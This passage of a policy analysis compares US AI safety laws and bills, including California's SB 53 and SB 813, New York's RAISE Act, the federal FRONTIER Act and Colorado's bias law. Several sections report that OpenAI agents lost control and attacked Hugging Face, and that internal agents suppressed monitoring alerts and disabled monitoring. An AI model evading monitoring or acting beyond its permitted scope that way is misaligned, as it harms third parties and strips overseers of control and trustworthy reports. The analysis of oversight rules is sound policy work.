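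Legislators then cut the bill back to satisfy its opponents. They dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and the attorney general's power to change which developers the law covers. They also removed contractors from the whistleblower rules, exempted false statements that a developer made reasonably and in good faith, and let developers keep risk assessments of internal models out of public view. They limited some categories of incident to cases that cause actual harm. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

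SB 53 also lacks the main liability and safety provisions of SB 1047. It does not require developers to take reasonable care, build a shutdown capability, or hold back a model that poses an unreasonable risk.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act followed a similar course. Its sponsors, Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, limited it to catastrophic harm and left out bias. The legislature passed it in June 2025 with a ban on releasing any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on condition that the legislature later amend it, as New York governors often do. Her changes removed the release ban, brought most of the text into line with SB 53, and cut the penalties by 90 percent. The law kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, and Hochul added an oversight office in the state's Department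 of Financial Services.

| | California, July 2025 | California, as signed | New York, June 2025 | New York, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties apply to developers with | Revenue above $100m | Revenue above $500m | Over $100m spent on training compute | Revenue above $500m |
| Ban on releasing unreasonably risky models | No | No | Yes | No |
| Usual deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
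| Maximum penalty | $10m | $1m | $10m, then $30m for repeat violations | $1m, then $3m for repeat violations |

New York's law, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It has no whistleblower protections of its own, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. An early version of the act required outside evaluation, but legislators removed that requirement after fierce opposition. As in California, developers need only disclose whether they used an outside evaluator.

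Illinois went further in 2026 with SB 315, by Representative Daniel Didech. It has the same basic structure of published safety plans, risk assessments and safeguards, but also requires outside evaluation. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) describes it as the first law in the country to require third-party safety auditors. A Michigan bill would also require them but is not close to passing. SB 315 does not include SB 1047's shutdown requirement, which CSIS found in none of the newer state bills.

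### How publication could raise spending

None of the three laws sets an amount that a developer must spend on safety. Disclosure can still raise spending, because a developer can get into legal trouble for breaking a promise it has published and because outsiders can compare what different developers promise. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes SB 53 as an attempt to turn voluntary commitments into public accountability that the state can enforce.

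The fines alone are too small to make developers spend more on safety. Anthropic's sales in the third quarter of 2026 were $16.8 billion, or about $127,000 a minute. At that rate, the company takes in California's maximum penalty of $1 million in eight minutes and New York's $3 million penalty for a repeat violation in 24 minutes. Even for a developer that barely qualifies as large, with $500 million in annual revenue, $1 million is only 0.2 percent of a year's sales.

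Suppose a developer promises the $50 million testing programme from the earlier examples and then quietly drops it. If there is a 20 percent chance that the state finds out and wins the maximum penalty for one violation, the expected fine is $200,000. The maximum penalty would pass $50 million after 50 days if a court treated each day without the promised tests as a separate violation, but it is unclear whether a court would do so.

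Losing customers can cost the developer much more than the fine. If being caught would also cost it $500 million in profit from lost business, its expected loss from breaking the promise is $100 million, or 500 times the expected fine, and it will run the tests. Investors could react similarly, because a company that misleads them about its safety work risks lawsuits and a lower share price. A developer that breaks its promises may also struggle to hire safety researchers, who are scarce.

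These reactions depend on outsiders being able to tell developers apart, and SB 53 helps less with this than it could because the framework's ten subjects do not include a budget. A customer can see that one developer promises outside testing and another does not, but cannot see which spends more on safety or whether either has cut back. Requiring developers to publish the money, staff and compute they devote to safety would make the comparison much easier, but would also give them a reason to relabel other work as safety.

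The laws also require little that the leading developers were not already doing. Wiener's office said that SB 53 codifies voluntary commitments by companies including Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. CSIS finds that modest state bills that mirror industry practice have generally become law, while stricter ones have failed. A developer that already keeps its commitments can comply by doing some extra paperwork. SB 53 is more likely to affect developers that have done less, or those that would otherwise abandon a practice when competition gets tougher.

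### The incentive to promise less

Requiring developers to keep their promises gives them a reason to promise less. Suppose two developers plan to spend the same amount on testing and are equally likely to fall behind schedule. One commits to specific tests before every release, and the other promises to test "as appropriate". If they fall behind, the first risks a fine, a deception lawsuit and bad publicity, while the second faces almost no legal risk for the same work.

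The fine adds little to this incentive, since a 10 percent chance of losing $1 million is an expected loss of only $100,000. Deception suits like California's against OpenAI are a larger worry for developers.

SB 53 requires a developer's framework to cover all ten subjects, and a developer that weakens its framework must publish the new version and explain why. But a vague framework can comply, and the state cannot reject a weak one. A developer could even drop a pledge to pause, as some already have, if it published a justification.

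A broken promise is also hard to detect. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the law has no systematic way of checking compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) similarly concludes that SB 53 makes developers disclose what they intend to do, but that preventing catastrophes requires verifying that they comply.

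Illinois's audits should make broken promises much easier to find. If an audit raised the chance of discovery in the earlier example from 20 to 90 percent, the expected loss of business would rise from $100 million to $450 million. The effect on what developers promise is less certain. A developer that expects an auditor to check every commitment has more reason to write few of them. But an audit also makes a specific promise more valuable, because customers can believe it. Without an audit, a careful developer's framework may look no better than a careless rival's, and neither gains much from promising more.

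Which effect is stronger will depend on what auditors check and report. If they check only whether a developer followed its own framework, a vague framework makes the audit easiest to pass. If they also report publicly on whether the commitments are clear and adequate, developers have a reason to avoid vagueness. But an auditor that wants to be rehired the next year may be reluctant to write such a report.

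### Support, opposition and campaign money

Anthropic supported SB 53 before it passed. Supporting the bill was probably easy for the company, since it already published a safety framework and had proposed its own transparency rules for legislators to adopt. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, which represent technology companies, opposed the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce and two other trade groups said they would oppose it unless legislators amended it, although the Assembly committee noted that some groups might not have had time to respond to the latest amendments.

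OpenAI asked Newsom in August 2025 to treat developers as complying with California's rules if they had signed up to similar federal or European ones. The final law granted part of this request by letting the Office of Emergency Services designate federal rules that meet certain conditions. When Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic expressed support for it and called for a federal law.

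OpenAI changed its position on SB 53 after its agents attacked Hugging Face. In August 2026, it said that California should amend the law to "expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The company had previously opposed the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). A stronger law would also bind OpenAI's competitors, so it would put the company at less of a disadvantage than tightening its own rules alone.

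Parts of the industry spent heavily against legislators who favoured such laws. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a political fund that can spend unlimited sums if it does not coordinate with candidates. Its main backers include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and it said it raised $125 million in 2025. It chose Bores as its first target when he ran for Congress in Manhattan. By February 2026 it had spent about $1.1 million on advertisements against him, which was more than the maximum penalty for a first violation of the law he sponsored.

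Anthropic gave $20 million that month to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safety rules. Brad Carson, one of the group's leaders, also heads Americans for Responsible Innovation, which proposed the 25 percent tax credit. A political fund linked to Public First Action spent $450,000 supporting Bores.

The advertisements against Bores attacked his earlier job at the data company Palantir rather than his views on AI, so they are poor evidence of what voters think about safety laws. The donors are unlikely to have feared a $1 million fine and were more likely trying to prevent stricter laws. A well-funded campaign against one sponsor may discourage legislators in other states from writing such laws.

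### SB 53's first year

Wiener said in February 2026 that it was too soon to judge SB 53, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). He thought the law would make a good national standard and predicted that audits could return under California's next governor.

The Hugging Face attack in July was the first serious test of California's SB 53. The state said the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The law's definitions help explain why. OpenAI had lost control of its agents, but loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. Deception by a model can count without injury, but only if the model deceives its own developer in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

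This is a serious flaw in a law meant to gather evidence. An incident that kills nobody can still show how a worse one might happen, which is why aviation regulators collect reports of near misses. The public learned about the attack because Hugging Face and OpenAI chose to disclose it. KQED reports that Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down on its own. Wiener told Pho that Newsom should have signed the original bill, SB 1047, whose reporting rule did not depend on anyone being hurt.

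In October, according to the Associated Press, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. This later case may fit the law's category for deceptive models better, because the agents were working inside the company. It would still be reportable only if the agents had used deception and their behaviour showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

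Outsiders cannot yet tell how many incidents developers have reported. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services does not have to publish its first annual summary until 1 January 2027. That summary will give only anonymous totals. The attorney general will start publishing similar figures on whistleblower reports. A low number of reported incidents would be hard to interpret, because it could mean that developers are careful, that they are not reporting incidents, or that the definition of an incident excludes most of what goes wrong.

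Enforcement has relied on older laws. In November, California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI under the Unfair Competition Law. SB 53's maximum penalty is 400 times what he is seeking per violation, so his choice of law suggests that the state did not see a clear violation of SB 53 in the attack itself. Bonta also complained that OpenAI's lack of transparency has left the full extent of its violations unknown, which is disappointing almost eleven months after a transparency law took effect.

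On 27 October, the Assembly's privacy committee held a hearing on the law's results. Legislators questioned company executives and outside experts about cases in which developers had lost control of AI agents (Leathley, 2026, *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*). The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said it was not acceptable to release such models and "then accept the consequences", and promised a package of bills in the next session. Earlier that month, Anthropic had written to Newsom that courts should be able to block AI programs that pose severe risks. The proposal goes well beyond SB 53 and is closer to the injunctions that SB 1047 would have allowed.

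There is no good evidence that SB 53 has changed what developers spend on safety. OpenAI's documented staff time on safety rose 77 percent during the law's first nine months. But OpenAI responded to the Hugging Face attack by saying it was investing "significantly more" in controlling its agents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Anthropic's 6 percent figure came from a post that SB 53 did not require. Without comparable figures from before 2026, nobody can separate the law's effect from the effects of the attack, rapid growth or public pressure.

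In September, Wiener, Bores and Didech, the sponsors of the three laws, called on the leading developers to negotiate a joint framework for pacing AI development, with independent verification. They did so because they expected the technology to move faster than legislation.

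## Outside verification and legal protection as the reward

Disclosure laws let outsiders read a developer's promises but give them few ways to check whether the developer keeps those promises. In March 2025 Jerry McNerney, a Democratic state senator in California, proposed giving developers protection from lawsuits if they let an outside body assess their systems. Governor Newsom signed McNerney's bill, SB 813, on 9 September 2026, but by then legislators had removed nearly all of the protection.

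### What SB 813 first offered

The first version of SB 813 would have had California's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models and applications. Certification would have been an affirmative defence in lawsuits over injury or property damage caused by a certified system, so a defendant who proved it would have won even if it had been careless. The defence would not have covered intentional misconduct. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) called this near total immunity.

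The defence also covered companies that used a certified system. The committee gave the example of a company that notices serious safety problems in its self-driving cars but puts them on the road anyway, and one of them kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could not have recovered damages from the company or the developer. The defence would also have given such a company a reason not to look for dangers, since what it knew might help to prove intent.

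The controls on the certifiers were weak. The attorney general would have had to designate at least one certifier, could not have changed a certifier's plan for assessing systems, and would have relied on each certifier to audit its own independence. Fathom, the organisation that sponsored the bill, thought only a few organisations, including itself, had the necessary expertise.

Trial lawyers and consumer groups opposed the bill. The Consumer Attorneys of California argued that courts already consider whether a defendant followed good safety standards. A sound certificate would therefore help a careful developer without any special rule, and no developer should benefit from a poor one.

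The California Chamber of Commerce and the trade association TechNet also opposed the bill, although AI companies stood to gain the protection. The Chamber objected to undefined terms such as "heightened care", and both groups complained that the bill shut industry out of the certifying bodies. They may have doubted that immunity was worth the risk of answering to certifiers they could not influence.

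### How the protection shrank

McNerney agreed to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption. According to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), a court would have presumed that the developer of a certified system took reasonable care, but admissible evidence to the contrary could overcome that presumption.

The presumption offered developers far less protection than the original defence. In an ordinary negligence case, the injured person already has to prove that the defendant was careless. If an expert testified that a developer had skipped a standard test, the presumption could stop applying, and the case would continue much as it would have without a certificate.

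| Version of SB 813 | Effect of a certificate or audit in court | Whom it protects |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Complete defence, except for intentional misconduct | Developers, deployers and users |
| May 2025 | Presumption of reasonable care, which contrary evidence can overcome | Developers |
| January 2026 | None | Nobody |
| September 2026, as signed | Relevant evidence, but not conclusive | Either side may benefit |

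By January 2026 the bill no longer included even the presumption, according to the provisions listed in the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026). A new state commission would have designated the certifiers, now called independent verification organisations. TechNet complained that the framework lacked "clear incentives". The complaint was reasonable, because developers would pay for certification without getting legal protection in return.

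A June 2026 version of the bill would have had the commission write a minimum standard for legal compliance and an advanced standard for systems that substantially exceeded it. The advanced standard could have given developers public credit for doing more than the minimum. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), the Chamber of Commerce objected that seven commissioners could not understand the risks of AI in every industry. The final law omits the commission and both standards.

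The law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to develop criteria for designating verifiers and procedures for suspending them. Developers do not have to hire a verifier, and failure to meet a standard does not by itself create liability. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

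That clause is all that remains of the safe harbour, and it adds little, since a court would probably have admitted the evidence anyway. It also applies to any audit, whatever the result, so a plaintiff could presumably cite one that found faults the developer then did not fix. A developer that expects bad findings may therefore prefer not to commission an audit.

The weaker bill passed easily. LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026) records an Assembly vote of 67 to 6, and the Senate approved the final text 37 to 0.

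### The auditor registry

Newsom signed a companion bill, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1405, on the same day. According to CIO Dive, it creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. SB 813 then lets the state designate auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks as independent verification organisations.

An earlier version would also have let the public report misconduct by auditors. The Government Operations Agency estimated that this programme would cost $5 million to $10 million a year to run, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025).

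The registry has little use at first. When the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reviewed SB 813 in July 2026, California had not enacted any requirement for independent audits of AI systems, despite repeated attempts. Legislators who wanted to require audits faced the objection that nobody was qualified to do them. An industry letter opposing AB 1405 had described the supply of AI auditors as "virtually non-existent" and the auditors as lacking common procedures or rules of professional conduct.

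The two laws partly address that objection. Omidyar Network's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan) Artificial intelligence* (2026), a letter of support from the eBay founder's philanthropic organisation, treats them as complementary parts of one framework. If California later requires audits, it will already have a way to decide who may carry them out. But the criteria for expert verifiers may not exist until 2028, so an audit mandate that took effect in 2027 would need interim rules.

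### What a safe harbour does to a developer's choices

Suppose a developer expects to pay $40 million a year in damages. If certification costs $15 million a year and removes 70 percent of that liability, or $28 million, the developer saves a net $13 million a year by getting certified.

Once certified, a developer has less reason to exceed the certified standard. Suppose it could add a safeguard that costs $4 million a year and cuts the remaining risk by a quarter. Without a certificate, the developer would add the safeguard because it saves $10 million in expected damages. Certification leaves the developer with only $12 million of liability, so the safeguard would save $3 million, less than it costs, and the developer would leave it out.

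| Developer's choice | Safety and certification costs | Expected damages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No certificate or extra safeguard | $0 | $40m | $40m |
| Extra safeguard only | $4m | $30m | $34m |
| Certificate removing 70% of liability | $15m | $12m | $27m |
| Same certificate plus safeguard | $19m | $9m | $28m |
| Certificate removing 55% of liability | $15m | $18m | $33m |
| Same certificate plus safeguard | $19m | $13.5m | $32.5m |

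A smaller reward works better in this example. If certification removed 55 percent of the developer's liability, its cheapest choice would be to get certified and add the safeguard. Below 50 percent it would not get certified, and above 60 percent it would drop the safeguard. Legislators do not know a developer's costs or expected damages, so they could not set the reward this precisely, but they can avoid offering protection close to 100 percent. Under the first version of SB 813, the extra safeguard would have saved a certified developer almost nothing.

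A generous safe harbour can still make the public safer if the certified standard is demanding. If the work needed for certification cut the risk by half, that would be better than the 25 percent cut from the safeguard. If it cut the risk by only 10 percent, the public would be worse off.

A safe harbour is valuable to a developer only if the developer would otherwise face liability. At these prices, a developer that expects to pay less than about $21 million a year in damages would not get certified. Developers may expect to pay far less than the full damage from a catastrophe, so a safe harbour gives them little reason to prevent one. Strengthening liability first would make the safe harbour more attractive.

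### Verifiers paid by the companies they assess

The California Senate Judiciary Committee warned that certifiers competing for clients could lower their standards. If a verifier earns $3 million a year from a developer and hopes to keep the contract for five years, a harsh report could cost it $15 million.

SB 813 allows a verifier to charge the developer reasonable market rates but bans any payment that depends on the result, such as a bonus for a favourable report. The developer can still hire a different verifier the next year.

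A better remedy is to stop the developer from choosing the verifier. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested this with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India. For one group of factories, they assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common pool and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80 percent less likely than others to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories in this group cut their pollution. The experiment changed several rules together, so it cannot show how much each contributed.

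Anthropic's June 2026 framework for regulating advanced AI proposes something similar. It suggests government or pooled funding for evaluators, so that none of them depends on a particular developer. It would also let evaluators publish their disagreements with a developer's risk report. A shared fund would work less well in AI than in Gujarat, because a few evaluators would repeatedly assess the same few developers, and the evaluators' staff might hope to work for those developers later. Rechecking some assessments would help.

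### Disclosure in exchange for immunity

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, proposed a federal safe harbour in June 2025 based on disclosure rather than outside verification. Her Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act would protect developers from lawsuits when professionals such as doctors, lawyers or engineers use AI to serve clients. To qualify, a developer would have to publish the main instructions that shape its model's behaviour and a model card, which describes the model's training, performance and limits. It would also have to tell professionals about known weaknesses and update its documents within 30 days of releasing a new version or finding a new way the model fails. The protection would not cover recklessness or deliberate misconduct.

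The argument for this exchange is that a professional can judge an AI system's advice and already owes the client a duty of care. A doctor who knows that a model often misreads one kind of scan can check those scans herself. Her malpractice insurer also has a reason to prefer better models, so the developer would still face some pressure.

But the RISE Act sets no minimum level of safety. A developer that honestly disclosed a high error rate would get the same immunity as one that spent heavily to reduce its errors. A doctor using the system would be responsible for errors she might not be able to detect, and the developer, which could fix them at the lowest cost, would have less reason to do so. The bill would also do almost nothing about catastrophic risk, since it concerns professional services to clients.

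Several states already give businesses legal protection for good cybersecurity. Under a 2018 Ohio law, a company sued over a data breach has an affirmative defence if its security programme reasonably conforms to a recognised framework, such as the one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. When the framework changes, the company has a year to conform to the new version. Utah passed a similar law in 2021. Connecticut's law, passed the same year, protects companies only from punitive damages, the extra sum a court can impose to punish a defendant. Texas has since included a safe harbour in its AI law.

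There seems to be no rigorous study of whether the cybersecurity laws made companies more secure. Companies settle many data breach cases, and courts dismiss others before anyone examines the defendant's security, so courts rarely test the defence fully. Insurers and large customers also push companies to adopt the same frameworks, which makes the effect of the laws hard to isolate.

Connecticut's approach is the most promising for AI because a developer that still has to compensate its victims has a reason to exceed the standard. Ohio's moving standard is also useful, although AI changes a lot in a year. The comparison with cybersecurity is weaker on the standards themselves, because security specialists had worked with their frameworks for years before legislators rewarded companies for following them.

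### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require outside verification for the biggest developers. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it in July after releasing a longer, 269-page draft with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would run the system.

A company's duties would depend on its revenue and its spending on AI development over the previous three years. The tiers are cumulative, so a very large developer would have all the duties in this table.

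| Tier | Test | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations | Publish a report on each new model, report safety incidents |
| Large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $50m and development spending of at least $1bn | Publish and follow a safety framework, register, hire an auditor every year |
| Very large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $5bn and development spending of at least $10bn | Hire a licensed verifier for continuous assessment |

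Anthropic would almost certainly be in the top tier. Its sales in the third quarter of 2026 alone were more than three times the revenue threshold, and its computing bill for training, research and internal use in the first half of the year was more than half the spending threshold.

To count as large, a developer must pass both financial tests. A laboratory that spent $20 billion on AI but sold nothing would not qualify, however dangerous its unreleased models were. It would have to report incidents but would not need a safety framework, an auditor or a verifier. This is a serious gap, because the bill otherwise covers models that developers use internally.

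The definition of development spending includes security and evaluation, so a company that had spent $9.95 billion could move into the top tier by adding $100 million of safety testing. Few companies will be that close to a threshold, but Congress could easily exclude safety work from the total. The under secretary could raise the thresholds but not lower them, so the bill could not expand to cover cheaper models if they gained dangerous capabilities. SB 1047's fixed cost threshold had the same problem.

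### Whether developers must follow the findings

The auditor of a large developer checks whether the company follows its own framework. The licensed verifier of a very large developer also judges whether the framework and safeguards are good enough. It would report at least every six months, in four steps:

1. The verifier sends its report to the developer and the under secretary at the same time.
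2. Within 14 days, the developer tells the verifier what it has done, or intends to do, about the recommended fixes.
3. Within another seven days, the verifier gives a signed opinion on whether those actions are adequate.
4. Within 30 days of getting the report, the developer sends the under secretary a summary that includes the opinion, and publishes a redacted copy of the report.

Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer could be fined up to $1 million a day for failing to hire a verifier, denying it access or not responding to its report. But the act sets no penalty for rejecting a fix the verifier recommends, and doesn't clearly require the developer to adopt one. It requires the under secretary to write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license", but this requirement appears in the section on licensing verifiers, and the quoted phrase probably refers to verifiers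 rather than developers.

Ignoring the verifier could still be expensive, because a rejected written warning could make carelessness easier to prove. If that raised the developer's share of the harm from 20 to 60 percent, the $50 million safety programme from the earlier examples would pay for itself. The under secretary could also respond to repeated findings by raising the minimum requirements for every developer's framework, which California cannot do under SB 53.

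The standard that verifiers apply is more lenient than a duty of care. Under it, a developer's safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model would bring $50 billion in benefits and has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, an expected loss of $10 billion. The model would pass even if the developer had refused to spend $1 billion on a safeguard that halved the risk and so prevented $5 billion of expected harm. A duty of care requires developers to take each precaution that is worth its cost, so it would require that safeguard.

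A verifier would lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. This would give verifiers a reason to report problems, which partly offsets their wish to please clients. The under secretary could also order a new assessment to check a verifier's findings, and government auditors would report every year on the verifiers' independence.

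The bill gives its legal protection to verifiers, not developers. A licensed verifier could be sued over a catastrophe only for death or serious injury caused by its wilful misconduct, and the victim would need clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, verifiers might refuse the work, since one accident could bankrupt them. But this immunity is so broad that it leaves the licence as the main check on a negligent verifier. A cap on damages instead would give verifiers more reason to be careful.

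### Emergency orders

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A verifier that found such a risk would have to refer it to the secretary within 72 hours. The secretary could issue a provisional order based on a preliminary judgment and, in the most urgent cases, could do so without warning the developer.

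A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and the developer could ask for a quick hearing. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it with new findings. Courts could not review a provisional order until a final one followed, except on constitutional grounds. These powers are strong, but the time limits and the need for new findings reasonably protect a company from a secretary who wants to punish it.

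Violating an order could bring a fine of up to $10 million a day. A developer with Anthropic's sales takes in that much every 80 minutes or so, so the fine alone might not stop it. Up to ten years in prison for anyone who wilfully breaks an order is a much better deterrent.

The bill would also make this the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Developers would benefit from knowing what procedure to expect, but the rule could cause trouble if an emergency did not fit that procedure.

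The incident reporting rule would improve on California's SB 53 by requiring developers to report any loss of control of a frontier model within 72 hours, even if nobody was hurt. OpenAI would have had to report the July attack on Hugging Face, which SB 53's reporting rule did not cover.

### Preemption as the reward

Another benefit developers would get in return for these duties is preemption, which means that a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject. AI companies want preemption because it would give them one set of rules and prevent stricter state laws.

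Congress first tried to give AI developers legal protection without requiring anything in return. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state laws that regulate AI, as part of the tax and spending bill. The Senate version tied the moratorium to federal broadband money. On 1 July senators voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill. It would have blocked state protections without putting any federal safety rules in their place, which made it easy to oppose.

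The FRONTIER Act is narrower and would preempt state requirements on AI developers only for disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. States could still enforce general laws that do not target AI developers, regulate how businesses use AI, and protect children. Victims could still sue developers for negligence. State attorneys general could opt in to receive federal reports and take developers to court for violations.

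The bill would probably displace the main parts of SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, along with Illinois's audit requirement. SB 813 should mostly survive because it does not oblige developers to do anything. The bill bars states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations", so much depends on whether "new" means created after the federal law passes or not contained in the federal law. Congress should specify which, because SB 53 would stay in force under the first reading.

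The timing is a bigger problem. The preemption section has no delayed start, but developers would have at least a year to publish their federal frameworks and hire auditors. Verification would begin up to a year after the government licensed the first verifier able to take on a client. If existing state laws stopped applying when the bill passed, developers would face weaker rules than they do now until the federal requirements took effect. Congress could avoid this by keeping each state rule in force until its federal replacement is working.

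Preemption is valuable to developers mainly because it blocks laws that states have not yet passed. Suppose federal verification costs a developer $30 million a year and preemption saves it $10 million a year in duplicate state paperwork. The developer would reject the trade on those terms alone. But if there is also a 10 percent chance each year that a state will impose a rule costing $500 million, blocking such rules is worth another $50 million a year on average, and the developer should accept.

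The FRONTIER Act would give developers only part of that insurance. It would preempt state law in three areas, and a state cap on automated research, a spending floor or a shutdown order does not clearly fit into any of them. Those could be the most expensive rules, so developers have a reason to push for broader preemption.

### A federal duty of care

Both a leaked Anthropic draft known as AEGIS and the Senate talks over a federal duty of care are part of the debate about what developers should accept in return for preemption. Anthropic's public position had already become much stricter by June 2026. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that testing of frontier models by outside experts should be mandatory, and that the government should be able to block or reverse the release of models that fail high safety standards.

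A duty of care would fill a gap in the FRONTIER Act, because a developer that rejected a worthwhile fix could be liable for breaking a federal rule. If victims could use it alongside their existing rights, developers would bear a larger share of the harm. But if it replaced state negligence law and only the federal government could enforce it, victims could be less protected than they are now, especially under an administration that did not want to bring cases.

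### Whether the exchange is worth making

The case for the exchange is strongest for catastrophic risk. A dangerous model can harm people in every state, and the federal government has intelligence about weapons and foreign threats that states lack. A national system could also support a few highly skilled verifiers instead of many weak ones. Developers may accept stricter checks if they need to satisfy only one regulator, and a bill that industry tolerates is more likely to pass.

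States have been the only American governments to pass broad laws on frontier AI safety, and they have learned from each other. Illinois, for example, added the audits that California had dropped. Sen. Jerry McNerney said that California had to act because Washington was "unable or unwilling" to assess AI's risks (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*). If Congress preempts state laws and the federal office then has too little money or a reluctant leader, states could not step in. An expiry date for preemption would reduce this danger by forcing Congress to review the system.

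On balance, the FRONTIER Act is a much better deal for the public than the moratorium because it imposes real duties and doesn't limit negligence suits. It would be a good deal if Congress fixed the timing and required developers either to adopt a verifier's most important recommendations or to justify refusing to a regulator that could overrule them.

The White House has emphasised preemption more than new duties. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot displace those laws by itself. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to preempt state laws that unduly burden AI and to stop states from penalising developers when other people misuse their models. It also advised against creating a new federal rulemaking body for AI. That advice is hard to reconcile with having an under secretary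 who would write rules for developers and license their verifiers.

Congress has little time left after the November 2026 elections to pass the House bill. If it does not pass before the session ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Becerra becomes governor of California the same month. The FRONTIER Act would probably block the licensed outside testing in the state's November plan. If California requires that testing first, developers will have more to gain from preemption, and Congress could ask for stricter duties in return.

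## Colorado and Texas: bias laws that reward risk management

Colorado Governor Jared Polis signed Senate Bill 24-205 in May 2024, ten months before McNerney offered AI companies legal protection in California. The Colorado law offered similar protection to companies that guard against discrimination. Polis asked legislators in his signing letter to change the law, and two years later they voted to replace it, before the state had enforced any of it. Texas legislators started with a draft much like Colorado's law but passed a ban that covers only intentional discrimination.

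### What Colorado required in 2024

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) required developers and deployers of AI systems to use reasonable care to protect Colorado residents from foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. Developers build or substantially modify the systems, and deployers, such as employers and lenders, use them. The law defined algorithmic discrimination as unlawful unequal treatment or impact on grounds such as race, sex, age or disability. A developer was responsible only for the uses it had intended and contracted for.

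The duty applied to "high-risk" systems, meaning those that make, or are a substantial factor in making, important decisions about education, jobs, lending, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services. The law had no threshold for computing power or revenue, so a ten-person company selling software that ranks job applicants owed the duty. A frontier developer did not owe it for a model that nobody used for such decisions.

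Showing adverse impact doesn't require proof that an employer or software company intended it. Suppose an employer's screening software passes 300 of 500 white applicants and 200 of 500 Black applicants. The Black pass rate of 40 percent is two-thirds of the white rate of 60 percent. Federal guidelines from 1978 generally treat a ratio below four-fifths as evidence of adverse impact, and the employer must then show that the test is related to the job.

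Developers had to tell deployers what kinds of data they had trained a system on, what its limits were, and how they had tested for and reduced discrimination. They also had to publish a summary of how they managed the risk. Deployers had to:

- run a risk management programme
- assess each system at least once a year, and check that it was not discriminating
- tell people before the system helped decide something important about them
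- give people the reasons for an unfavourable decision and a chance to correct their data and appeal

Deployers with fewer than 50 employees could skip the programme and the assessments if they met certain conditions, such as not training the system on their own data. A company had to tell the attorney general within 90 days of discovering that its system had discriminated.

### How compliance became legal protection

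Only the attorney general could enforce the law. A violation counted as a deceptive trade practice, which carries a penalty of up to $20,000 under Colorado's consumer protection act. A court can count each affected consumer as a separate violation. The law gave companies two ways to protect themselves.

1. If a company met all the specific duties, such as documentation and assessments, a court would presume that it had used reasonable care, though the attorney general could rebut this.
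2. A company that had violated the law could still win if it proved two things. It had to have found and fixed the violation through feedback, internal review or adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the system fail). It also had to comply otherwise with a recognised risk framework, such as the one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) together with a matching international standard.

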